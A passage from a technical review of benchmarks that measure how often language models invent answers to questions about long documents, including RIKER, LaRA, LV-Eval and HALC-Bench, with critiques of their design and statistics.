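RepLiQA's documents average about 970 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens, so the results don't show how models behave with long contexts. Monteiro and colleagues released the dataset in stages to delay contamination, but the last part went online in June 2025, and any model trained since then may have seen all of it. Anyone using RepLiQA now should repeat the closed-book test first. RIKER, the subject of the next section, uses generated documents instead.

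### Matching a real text with a fictitious twin

Every model tested on both datasets scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, even when given the document. Command R+ scored 86% on TriviaQA and 46% on RepLiQA. Monteiro and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models rely more on memory than on reading. But the two datasets have different documents and questions, and RepLiQA's reference answers are often whole sentences, which are harder to match than a name.

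In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) criticize an earlier benchmark for comparing unrelated real and fictitious sets in this way. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and made ten fictitious versions of each, replacing the names, numbers and dates but keeping the structure. They used rules to ensure, for example, that the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Every version of an article had the same 12 questions, adjusted for the new names.

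All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The accuracy of the best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. But of the 325 wrong answers it gave to questions that required reasoning and whose answers had changed, only about six or seven matched the real article. Familiar subject matter seems to help a model follow a passage even when the model does not simply repeat a remembered answer.

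Some questions could not be answered from the passage. On these, the researchers found no consistent difference between real and fictitious versions, so MemoReason provides little evidence that familiarity raises the fabrication rate. Its passages are even shorter than RepLiQA's documents, so it does not show whether the same holds for longer texts.

### Replaced names at up to 256,000 words

Writing or rewriting a whole novel by hand would be expensive, so long-document tests usually change only selected names. *LV-Eval*, by Yuan, Ning and colleagues, has 1,729 English and Chinese questions, each with contexts of five lengths from 16,000 to 256,000 words. The longer contexts mix the relevant documents with more unrelated ones. In six of the 11 question sets, annotators replaced key names and phrases throughout the text, questions and answers. In one example, they replaced "Albert Einstein"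 with "David Beckham", so the correct answer to a question about the founder of modern physics is David Beckham. A model that answers "Einstein" is relying on its training.

Yuan and colleagues checked the effect with a closed-book test on one set of questions. Without any text, the small open model Yi-6B-200k scored 16.1 out of 100 on the original questions and 6.1 after the replacements. With the edited text, it scored 23.6 at 16,000 words, 9.9 at 64,000 and 2.0 at 256,000. From 64,000 words upward, it did worse with the edited text than from memory on the original questions. If the test had kept the real names, the model might have scored higher by ignoring the text than by reading it. Closed-book controls matter most in the longest tests, where the model's reading is weak enough for recall to dominate the score.

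Replacing one famous name with another can contradict what a model learned in training. If David Beckham's name replaces Einstein's in a text about a German-American physicist, a wrong answer may reflect that conflict rather than failed lookup. Tighidet and colleagues found a similar effect in MemoReason. When they replaced only some of the names and numbers in a passage, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. An invented name would avoid the conflict over Beckham, but the remaining real details would still point to Einstein.

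Replacing names can also introduce errors. *LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined ∞Bench, the set of renamed novels that HELM Long Context uses, and found questions about names that did not appear in the supplied text. A failed replacement turns an ordinary question into an absence probe. If the model correctly replies that there is no such character, the grader will mark it wrong.

### LaRA's recent texts and "not mentioned" questions

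LaRA has 2,326 questions on contexts of nearly 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Like NoCha, it relies partly on recent texts that the models it tested were unlikely to have seen in training. Its financial reports and academic papers date from 2024, but its novels are old ones from Project Gutenberg, so the researchers had GPT-4o replace the characters' names and then write questions with the new names.

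Recent text is natural and needs no editing, but it is new only for a while. Models trained in 2026 may well have 2024 company reports in their training data. New text can also repeat old facts, as when a company's annual report restates the previous year's figures, which it usually does and which a model may have already learned. HALC-Bench, covered in a later section, uses more recent company transcripts.

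LaRA is especially useful for existence questions because one of its four tasks consists of questions about things the text seems likely to cover but does not mention. The table compares accuracy on that task and on LaRA's location task, where the answer is in a single sentence or paragraph. The models received the whole text.

| Model | Location, 32,000 tokens | Location, 128,000 | Not mentioned, 32,000 | Not mentioned, 128,000 |
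|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 85% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 82% | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 75% | 74% | 44% |

These models found facts about equally well at both lengths but were much worse at recognizing that something was missing from the longer texts. If most errors on the second task were invented answers, GPT-4o's fabrication rate rose from about 28% to 44%. A test with only answerable questions would have missed this decline, which fits the earlier argument that more text offers more chances for a false match.

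Results with retrieval also support that explanation. When the models received only five passages of about 600 tokens each, chosen by a search system, accuracy on the "not mentioned" questions at the longer length rose from 56% to 67% for GPT-4o and from 78% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The longer contexts are different documents with different questions, so the comparison across lengths is not exact. GPT-4o wrote most of the questions and graded the replies, and people checked samples. Longer texts probably have more details wrongly labeled as missing, which could explain part of the decline.

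### Changing a fact that the model knows

Replacing names makes recall less useful, while changing a fact that a model already knows lets researchers measure how often it prefers recall to the text. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages whose answers were names, dates or numbers and replaced each answer with another of the same type. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. A model asked whom the United States fought in the First World War would then answer "Taiwan" if it relied on the text and "Germany" if it relied on its training.

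From such answers they calculated the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = answers from training / (answers from training + answers from the text)

The researchers included only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. For their main model, a version of Google's T5, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. On the training questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest version (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

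Training the model to follow the text of edited passages reduced the ratio on the familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised the share of exactly right answers on unedited news articles from 21.4% to 25.8%.

The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the original answer nor the edited one. If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the edited one 40 times and something else 40 times, its ratio is 33%, although the text supported only 40% of its answers. In one case, the edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (it really means "the crazy chicken"). The model answered "the oiled bird", which is a hallucination but does not affect the ratio.

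A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Longpre and colleagues' selection does not rule this out, because a model given the original passage could answer correctly just by reading it. Testing each question closed-book first and keeping only those the model gets right would solve the problem.

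Results vary widely with the evidence supplied. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on the same kind of search questions when models had trained on several passages at a time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluently written false passages 96% of the time, and attributes the difference from Longpre's result to the quality of the evidence. Simple substitution leaves some awkward sentences. Human graders judged that 84% of Longpre and colleagues' edited answers fit the passage grammatically, compared with 98% of the originals.

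Fang and colleagues applied the method to longer documents in *LastingBench*. They used a reasoning model to find the evidence for an answer, wrote several contradictory versions and kept the one that conflicted most with the model's apparent knowledge. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. They attribute such drops to the loss of help from memory, but one of their edits changes "Dubai" to "Mars", and such an implausible change could reasonably make a model less likely to give the answer in the text. Random replacements lowered scores less, which is consistent with either explanation.

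### Deleting a fact that the model knows

Deleting information from a text is a closer match to existence questions. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 39 open models the same question with two versions of a text, one with the key information and one without it. A model should answer in the first case and decline in the second.

Most of the models leaned toward answering. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the questions when the key information was missing and declined 7% when it was present. Turning on reasoning mode made the imbalance worse for Qwen3.6-27B. The share of questions it answered when it should have declined rose from 28% to 57%, while the share it wrongly declined fell only from 6% to 2%.

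The researchers call it "leakage" when a model gives the correct answer although the text no longer supports it. This is the same error as in the vanishing cat example, except that the question asks for a detail. Leakage is a better sign of recall than the overall rate of unsupported answers, which also includes wrong guesses. A few leaked answers may be lucky guesses or inferences from the remaining text, so a test should also include deleted facts that no model could know.

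Recall can also produce false denials. One part of the benchmark includes accurate texts and versions that contradict the real world. Both contain the answer, but Qwen3-8B (reasoning off) declined 14% of the questions on the accurate texts and 46% on the contradictory ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 declined 8% and 24%. These models were more likely to treat information as missing when it conflicted with their training. Testers who only delete facts would miss this error, so some questions in an existence test should be about false statements they have added.

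### When the document is wrong

A model that rejects a false document may be doing what the user wants. One ClashEval question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The reference page gives 30 mg, and one altered version gives 300 mg, which a doctor would not want the model to repeat.

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model follows a false document. When the model's closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus kept its own answer 59% of the time and adopted the document's 31% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 33% and 61%. These figures give memorization ratios of 65% for Claude Opus and 35% for GPT-4o. Claude Opus had the highest ratio of the six models, and ClashEval ranked it first, though a test of faithfulness to the text would rank it last.

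FaithEval, a benchmark with 4,992 questions, uses the opposite rule. When a text contains false statements, a model gets credit only if its answer agrees with them, according to *aiXamine* (2025), which includes FaithEval in a larger set of safety tests. The same answer can therefore be marked correct on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

Both rules are reasonable if the question specifies which source to use. "What is the maximum dose of olanzapine?" is about medicine, while "What maximum dose does this leaflet give?" is about the leaflet. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the document less often when they told it to use reasonable judgment than when they forbade it to use its own knowledge. A test that leaves the source unclear partly measures how a model interprets the question.

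Clear wording settles what the correct answer is, but models do not always comply. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse on tasks requiring knowledge when the correct answer contradicted the model's training. The opposite failure also occurs. In a test cited in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, but its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included plausible text that contradicted the right answer.

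The most helpful reply to the olanzapine question may give both figures and say where each comes from. A grader that looks for a single number cannot score such a reply properly, so the test needs a rule for it. Questions about deleted facts largely avoid this problem, because deletion need not make the document false. If a reader asks whether an edited copy of *Alice* mentions a vanishing cat, the model can correctly reply that this copy does not, and add from recall that the published book does.

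## Questions about invented people and missing clauses: RIKER

RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating) uses a program to make up a set of facts and then generate documents that state them. The tester therefore knows from the start what the documents do and don't contain, and doesn't have to find every trace of a fact to delete it from a real book. Roig (2025) introduced the benchmark in December 2025 in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* and used it to test 33 models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which appeared in March 2026, reports a larger study of 35 models. Roig works for Kamiwaza, a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

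### From a database to a set of documents

The program first fills shared pools with invented names and addresses. It then links these in a database, which records who leases what from whom, at what rent, between which dates, and which optional clauses each lease has or lacks. Finally, it fills in templates for three kinds of document: commercial leases, field reports by sales agents, and staff evaluations. The documents vary in tone (from formal to casual), section order and standard phrases, but no language model writes any of the text.

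All three kinds of document draw on the same pools, so the agent who closed a lease can also write a field report and be the subject of a staff evaluation. If the program chose names separately for each document, an employee might have a different manager in each one, and a question about which manager wrote the most evaluations would make little sense.

In the December study, the smallest set had 110 documents (10 leases, 44 field reports and 56 evaluations) and the largest had 637, including 60 leases. The model received the whole set with every question, without a search system to select the relevant documents. A tester who suspects contamination can generate a new set with different names and numbers. When Roig tested four models on four such sets, overall accuracy varied by 1.5 percentage points for the two best models and by 6.1 for the weakest.

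### The twelve question levels

The program also generates the questions from the database, at 12 levels.

| Levels | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L01–L04 | Find a fact in one document | The monthly rent on a lease |
| L05–L10 | Combine facts from several documents | The number of leases a landlord has |
| L11 | Recognize that a person or company is nowhere in the documents | The rent on a lease between two parties who don't exist |
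| L12 | Recognize that one document lacks an optional field | The pet deposit on a lease with no pet clause |

The first four levels range from facts stated outright to facts that meet several conditions, such as the agent for a lease with two named parties and a given start date. RIKER measures grounding accuracy by the accuracy on these levels. The middle levels cover counting, sums, comparisons, lists, multi-step questions and periods of time. Roig reports them separately because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic rather than an invented fact. The fabrication rate is the error rate on L11 and L12.

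Grounding accuracy may also include a few questions about things that are missing, because L03 asks about optional sections. The correct answer to Roig's example, a question about a pet deposit, may be "N/A".

### How the program knows that something is absent

For an L11 probe, the program takes names from the pool that appear in no document. They look like the names in the documents, but the database has no record of them. If a model gives a monthly rent for a lease between two such people, it cannot have found that lease in the text.

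For an L12 probe, the program looks up which optional clauses a particular lease lacks. If one lease has no pet clause and the next sets a pet deposit of $250, the correct answer to a question about the first lease's pet deposit is "N/A". A tester can rule out a pet clause under another name by checking the templates alone, since every sentence comes from them.

L12 questions are probably harder than L11 questions. A model can answer an L11 question correctly by detecting that the name never appears. In an L12 question, the lease exists but lacks the requested field, which nearby leases may contain. This is closer to the adversarial version of POPE, in which the absent object is one that usually appears with the objects present. A model that answers "$250" has mixed up two leases rather than made up a number, but its answer still counts as a fabrication.

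Roig's tables combine L11 and L12, so readers cannot tell which kind of question caused the errors. If a test had equal numbers of each, a model that got every L11 question right and every L12 question wrong would have a fabrication rate of 50%, and so would a model that failed half of each. The two models would need different remedies.

A program scores the answers against the database. It matches names exactly, extracts numbers in any format, ignores the order of lists, and accepts known equivalents of "Unknown" and "N/A". This avoids the errors of model graders but requires answers in a fixed format, so the questions include instructions such as "Reply with only the number". On an absence probe, that wording could lead a model to invent a number. The prompts in RULER and HELM Long Context similarly leave little room to report that something is missing.

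### Fabrication rates in the March 2026 study

The 35 models in the March study were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and ranged from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig tested them with contexts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and at four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Roig ran each combination eight times. The study used 172 billion tokens, more than 99% of them input, because a model has to read all the documents again for every question.

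The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models achieved at each length, whatever the temperature or chip.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
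| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rates at the two shorter lengths, 1.19% and 3.19%, and Qwen3 Next had the lowest at the longest, 10.25%. At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated answers to about 25% of the probes, and only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%.

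Roig describes these as best-case figures, and choosing the lowest of several results also favors results that are low by chance. Llama 3.1 70B's lowest rate was 49.5%, but its rate was 53.0% at the temperature that gave it the highest overall accuracy. For DeepSeek V3.1 at 32,000 tokens, the lowest rate was 6.35% on Nvidia chips and 14.38% on AMD chips. Roig suspects that the two sets of machines had different versions of the software that runs the models. For the other models compared at temperature zero, the fabrication rate differed by less than 3 percentage points between chips.

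### Does fabrication rise with context length?

Roig calls context length the strongest driver of increased fabrication. The best rates were 1.19%, 3.19% and 10.25% as contexts grew, but the last figure belongs to a different model, so they don't show how steeply any one model's rate climbs. Five models stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens. Roig tested only one of them, Qwen3 Next, at 200,000, having left out models not built for contexts that long. The finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens therefore comes from a group that lacked most of the strongest candidates. Qwen3 Next's rate rose only from 7.0% at 128,000 tokens to 10.3% at 200,000.

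A fairer comparison uses only the 11 models that Roig tested at all three lengths. Their best rates averaged 24% at 32,000 tokens, 27% at 128,000 and 39% at 200,000, so most of the increase came at the longest length. GLM 4.6 accounts for much of the increase, but without that model the averages still rise from 25% to 28% to 36%.

GLM 4.6 was one of the best models at 32,000 tokens, with a fabrication rate of 7%, but the worst at 200,000, with about 70%, so short-context tests alone would have missed the problem. Its grounding accuracy also fell from 95% to 58%, so it did worse on more than absence probes. The December study had found a similar rise in fabrication with different questions, from 10% to 79%, which makes a fluke unlikely.

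Testers cannot calculate a model's fabrication rate on long contexts from its rate on short ones. In the December study, the number of documents rose from 110 in the shortest contexts to 637 in the longest. If the March sets were of similar size and each document had the same independent chance of producing a false match, a model with a fabrication rate of 7% on the shortest contexts would reach about 34% on the longest. Qwen3 Next stayed far below that, and GLM 4.6 went far above it.

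### Grounding and fabrication as separate abilities

Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air had similar grounding accuracy at 32,000 tokens (90% and 91%), but Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the absence probes, while GLM did so for 3.4%.

Caution alone does not explain the gap, because GLM 4.5 Air did not miss more of the facts in the documents than Llama 3.1 70B did. If we treat grounding accuracy as a hit rate and fabrication as a false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) is about 3.2 for GLM 4.5 Air and 1.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. These values are rough because a grounding question requires the right answer, not just a "yes", but the difference is large.

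Roig goes further and calls the two abilities "weakly correlated", but the published results for the 35 models don't support that. At 32,000 tokens, the correlation between grounding accuracy and fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that are good at finding facts usually fabricate less. But the exceptions are big enough that one measure can't replace the other. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 both had grounding accuracy of about 97%, but Maverick fabricated more than four times as often as DeepSeek.

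Size doesn't explain the exceptions well. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the lowest fabrication rate was 40% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 49.5% for the 70-billion and 27% for the 405-billion. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does, and attributes this to training. Two versions of Qwen3 4B support the point about training, since the original fabricated answers to 57% of the probes and an updated version of the same size to 25%. But family isn't a reliable predictor either. GLM 4.7's lowest rate at 32,000 tokens was 16%, more than ten times GLM 4.5's.

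### Temperature

Developers often set the temperature to zero when they want factual answers. Roig argues against doing this by default, partly because higher temperatures "reduce fabrication for the majority of models". This claim rests on 90 combinations of model, context length and chip. Temperature zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 (47%), and one of the three higher settings (0.4, 0.7 or 1.0) did in the other 48 (53%).

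The higher temperatures have three chances to win this comparison, while zero has only one. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would win about 22 of the 90 comparisons. Zero won nearly twice that many, while the other three averaged 16 each. The count therefore does not show that raising the temperature reduces fabrication. If anything, zero looks like the best single choice.

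Even that conclusion is tentative, because the same model appears in several of the 90 combinations, so they are not independent, and ties could affect the count. A better test would choose one higher temperature in advance, compare it directly with zero and report the size of the difference. The differences may be small, since Roig found that changing the temperature rarely moved a model's overall accuracy by more than 3 points.

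The March results make a stronger case against temperature zero for a different problem, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at temperature zero, 11% at 0.4, 6% at 0.7 and 2% at 1.0. Eight of the ten cases with notable rates of looping showed the same steady decline. However, Roig's December study found that loops came mainly from questions that combine several documents and rarely from absence probes, so they have little bearing on fabrication. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 at 200,000 tokens, looping replies fell from 184 to 4, but accuracy also fell, from 37% to 27%.

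### Why repeated runs do not replace new questions

Qwen3 Next's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens was 40.9% in the December study, while its best rate at that length in March was about 7%. The small number of questions behind the December figure partly explains the gap. The December test had 110 questions at that length, about 10% of them absence probes. The published rates fit 11 probes with eight runs each, or 88 answers, and 40.9% is 36 of those 88.

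Asking a model eight times about the same pet deposit, which the lease doesn't mention, shows how consistently it answers that question, but not how it would handle another lease or a missing termination fee. If the model gives the same answer every time, the tester learns nothing more from the last seven runs about how often it fabricates in general.

A standard formula from survey statistics makes this precise. Suppose a test has *n* questions with *r* runs each and finds a fabrication rate of *p*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between runs of the same question. It is 0 if a repeat is as informative as a new question and 1 if the result never changes. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

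√[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*nr*) × (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*) ].

If *ρ* is 0, the standard error for Qwen3 Next's 36 out of 88 is about 5 points, and the true rate probably lies between 31% and 51%. If *ρ* is 1, the standard error is about 15 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 70%. More runs would not narrow the second range, because *r* cancels out and only *n* remains.

The same problem affects good scores. GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing in eight runs of the 11 probes. If its 88 answers were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that its true fabrication rate is below about 3.4%. If the eight runs always agreed, that upper bound would rise to about 24%.

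The December study also included a larger test, with four sets of 150 probes on one collection of documents. The paper gives the length as 128,000 tokens, but its token counts come to about 27,500 per question, which fits the 32,000-token collection. In this test, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate was 2.1% and Qwen3 Next's was 19.9%, half its earlier figure. The first test had so few probes that this drop could easily be due to chance.

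Even 150 probes leave some uncertainty. Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 11.2% of one set and 18.5% of another, although each figure came from eight runs on the same documents. This 7.3-point difference was among the three largest, as seven of the ten models varied by less than 4 points across the sets.

The further drop from 19.9% to 7% for Qwen3 Next is less likely to be due to chance. The March rates at 32,000 tokens are consistent with a test of 126 probes, and even if the repeated runs added no information, the difference would be more than four times its standard error. Something else probably changed between the studies, such as the documents, the mix of L11 and L12 probes or the software. DeepSeek V3.1's rate also fell, from 17.3% in the larger December test to a best rate of 6.35% in March, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 38.8% to 49.5%. RIKER rates from different studies are therefore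 not directly comparable, even for the same model and context length.

The March study is less precise than its 172 billion tokens make it sound. Its published rates are consistent with only 539 different absence questions: 126 at 32,000 tokens, 180 at 128,000 and 233 at 200,000. GLM 4.5's best rate of 1.19% is 12 fabrications in 1,008 answers, which could have come from as few as two questions. Since the program can generate new questions automatically, Roig could have used the same computing power to ask 1,008 different questions once each. A few repeats are useful for measuring how consistent a model is, but most of the computing power would be better used on new questions.

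### Synthetic documents and commercial interests

RIKER's documents are tidier than most real files. Roig notes that they lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting and contradictions between sources, and that all are in English. Roig argues that success on them does not guarantee success on real documents, but that a system unable to extract facts from them will also fail on real ones. The second claim is reasonable for grounding but less clear for fabrication, because a collection with dozens of similar leases offers many chances to take a missing figure from the wrong one. A lawyer's file on a single property might be messier but contain fewer such distractors.

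Kamiwaza has a commercial interest in how businesses choose and test AI systems, and Signal65, an analyst firm, lent the servers for both studies. Roig discloses that generative AI drafted most of the text of both papers before people revised it. Some numbers don't agree. For example, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting is 1.88% in one table of the March paper and 1.29% in another. Roig promises to release the documents, questions and raw answers, which would allow others to check the results. Roig says that as of March 2026, nobody had independently replicated the findings with another method.

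### Newer models in June 2026

The March study did not include proprietary models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports a newer run from June that added several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models but not Claude or Gemini. The June run covers 91 models at 32,000 tokens, 72 at 128,000 and 54 at 200,000, counting different settings of the same model separately. It is not an independent replication, because Lewis works for Signal65, which produced the report with Kamiwaza, and Signal65's web page of the same title, which summarizes the report, labels it as commissioned research.

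The table shows grounding accuracy at 32,000 tokens and fabrication rates at all three lengths. The fabrication rates are calculated from the published accuracy on absence probes. "Reasoning" means the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Model | Grounding accuracy | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B, reasoning | 99.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
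| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 97.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 97.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no reasoning | 99.1% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning | 99.7% | 28.4% | 27.4% | 32.7% |

On long contexts, the best models' fabrication rates are now far below the March rates. At 200,000 tokens, 18 of the 54 entries had fabrication rates below 10%, and the best were below 1%. Lewis does not give the number of questions or the temperatures, so readers cannot tell whether a difference as small as that between 0.3% and 0.7% is meaningful.

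Lewis also concludes that context length affects fabrication less than it affects retrieval. Accuracy on absence probes fell by an average of 2.8% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and by 9.8% between 32,000 and 200,000. On questions that combine several documents, it fell by 16.5% and 25.6% over the same ranges. Roig's emphasis is different, but the March results for the 11 models tested at every length show a similar pattern, with little change up to 128,000 tokens and more beyond it.

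Reasoning sharply reduced fabrication for some models. At 32,000 tokens, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super fabricated answers to 70% of the probes without reasoning and 2% with it, and GPT-5.4's rate fell from 16% to 1.6%. Qwen3.6 27B's rate rose from 14% to 28%. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with this model when they removed key information from texts, so it is probably not specific to RIKER's leases. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6 27B had the highest grounding accuracy of all 91 entries despite its high fabrication rate.

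## Unmentioned company figures in million-token contexts: HALC-Bench

HALC-Bench uses real transcripts of company earnings calls in contexts of up to a million tokens, whereas RIKER's longest contexts held 200,000 tokens of generated documents. On these quarterly calls, a company's executives report its results and take questions from financial analysts. Dilmegani, in *HALC-Bench* (2026), gave 11 models 204 claims about figures that a particular call never discusses, so the correct answer is always "not mentioned".

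The benchmark comes from AIMultiple, an employee-owned industry analyst firm. AIMultiple's *The Economics Behind Objective Analysis* states that AI developers and software vendors subscribe to the firm's benchmarking services but cannot influence results or withdraw from a benchmark.

### A claim about Docusign's carbon emissions

One of the claims is that Docusign, which sells electronic-signature software, reported 8,700 metric tons of Scope 1 and 2 carbon emissions for the fourth quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Scope 1 and 2 emissions come from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. The company's transcript, *Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), covers revenue, profit margins, share buybacks and the number of employees, but nobody on the call mentions carbon or emissions.

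Dilmegani took the transcripts from the Motley Fool, an investment website, and chose ones published after the models' training data ended, so that no model could recall them. The call being asked about sits 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through the context, among other documents. Docusign's call is roughly 10,000 words long, so a million tokens would fit about 75 calls of that length.

### Checking absence with keywords

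For each transcript, the testers listed kinds of figures it lacked and wrote a realistic claim about each. A program then searched the transcript for three to eight keywords per claim. The keywords for emissions included "carbon emissions", "scope 1", "scope 2", "ghg" and "co2". If any keyword appeared, the testers dropped the claim. They reviewed the remaining claims by hand.

A keyword search misses a figure that a speaker describes in other words. None of those five keywords would match "our greenhouse gas footprint fell to 8,000 tons". A careful reviewer would notice such a sentence, but Dilmegani doesn't say whether the reviewers reread whole transcripts or how many claims they removed.

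The keyword search also rejects some of the best absence probes. For example, Docusign's chief financial officer said that stock-based compensation had grown 2% over the year but gave no dollar amount. A claim that it came to $600 million would test whether a model can detect that the call mentions the topic but not the figure. The search would reject that claim because "stock-based" appears in the call. The remaining claims are about topics the call never mentions, so they should be easier for models.

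### Figures from other companies' calls

Other documents in the context often discuss the same kind of figure for a different company. A manufacturer's call might give its emissions for the same quarter, and a model asked for Docusign's emissions may report the manufacturer's instead. This is misattribution, the same mistake as quoting the pet deposit from another lease in RIKER's files.

Earnings calls make the mistake easy because speakers can talk at length without naming their company. Docusign's executives name theirs often, but its chief financial officer discusses results and forecasts for more than 1,000 words without doing so, using phrases such as "our balance sheet" and "we ended the quarter". Much of that passage could come from another company's call. To answer correctly, a model must find the right transcript, keep track of where it begins and ends, and ignore matching figures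 outside it.

Dilmegani argues that these distractors help to isolate hallucination, but the published results do not separate misattributed figures from invented ones. Testing the same claims in a context with no other financial documents would separate the two. If most of a model's errors disappeared, those errors were probably misattributions.

### Is it fair to count "no" as an error?

A model can answer "yes", "no" or "not mentioned", and only "not mentioned" earns a point. Answering "yes" means confirming a figure that isn't in the context. Dilmegani considers "no" the most diagnostic error because rejecting 8,700 tons implies that the model saw a different number.

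A "no" to a claim about an unmentioned figure may mean only that nothing in the call supports it. Someone who had read the whole transcript could naturally answer that way. *LLMpedia* (2026), which uses a model to check claims against evidence, gives the model a strict rule never to treat a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, along with three worked examples. Without that rule, a model confuses "does not mention" with "refutes" and labels too many claims false. Dilmegani doesn't publish HALC-Bench's prompt, so readers cannot tell how clearly it explained the three answers.

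A model can also answer "no" from recall. The claim is about what Docusign reported, not what its executives said on the call, and the company publishes its emissions elsewhere. In *Docusign Impact Report FY26*, chief executive Thygesen writes that the company met its 2050 target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions ahead of schedule. DitchCarbon's *Docusign*, a profile in a database of corporate emissions, puts those emissions at about 452 metric tons for 2025. A model that had learned this in training would have good reason to reject 8,700 tons for a single quarter, but its answer would be right about the company and wrong about the transcript.

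The scoring program may add errors. Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench*, a companion test with true and false claims, describes a program that first searches a reply for phrases such as "not mentioned" or "not discussed", then looks for "yes" or "no" if it finds none. If HALC-Bench uses the same method, it could mark "No, the call gives no emissions figure" wrong, even though the reply correctly denies that the figure was given.

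Counting "no" as an error is fair if the prompt defines what each answer means. If it doesn't, the error rate is only an upper limit on the fabrication rate. Claude Opus 4.8 got 38 of the 204 claims wrong, but if it answered "no" to all 38 and meant "unsupported", it fabricated nothing. The published scores do not separate "yes" from "no", and AIMultiple reserves its more detailed data for paying members. The tester could settle most cases by asking, after each "no", what figure the call gives instead. A model that had mixed up two companies would name a number, which the tester could trace to its source.

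### Scores by position

The table gives the percentage of claims that each model correctly called "not mentioned".

| Model | Context tested (tokens) | Call at 10% | Call at 50% | Call at 90% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (file search) | 850,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 97.1 | 100 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
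| Kimi K2.6 | 200,000 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 150,000 | 100 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1,000,000 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 200,000 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 82.4 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 73.5 | 82.4 | 63.2 | 73.0 |
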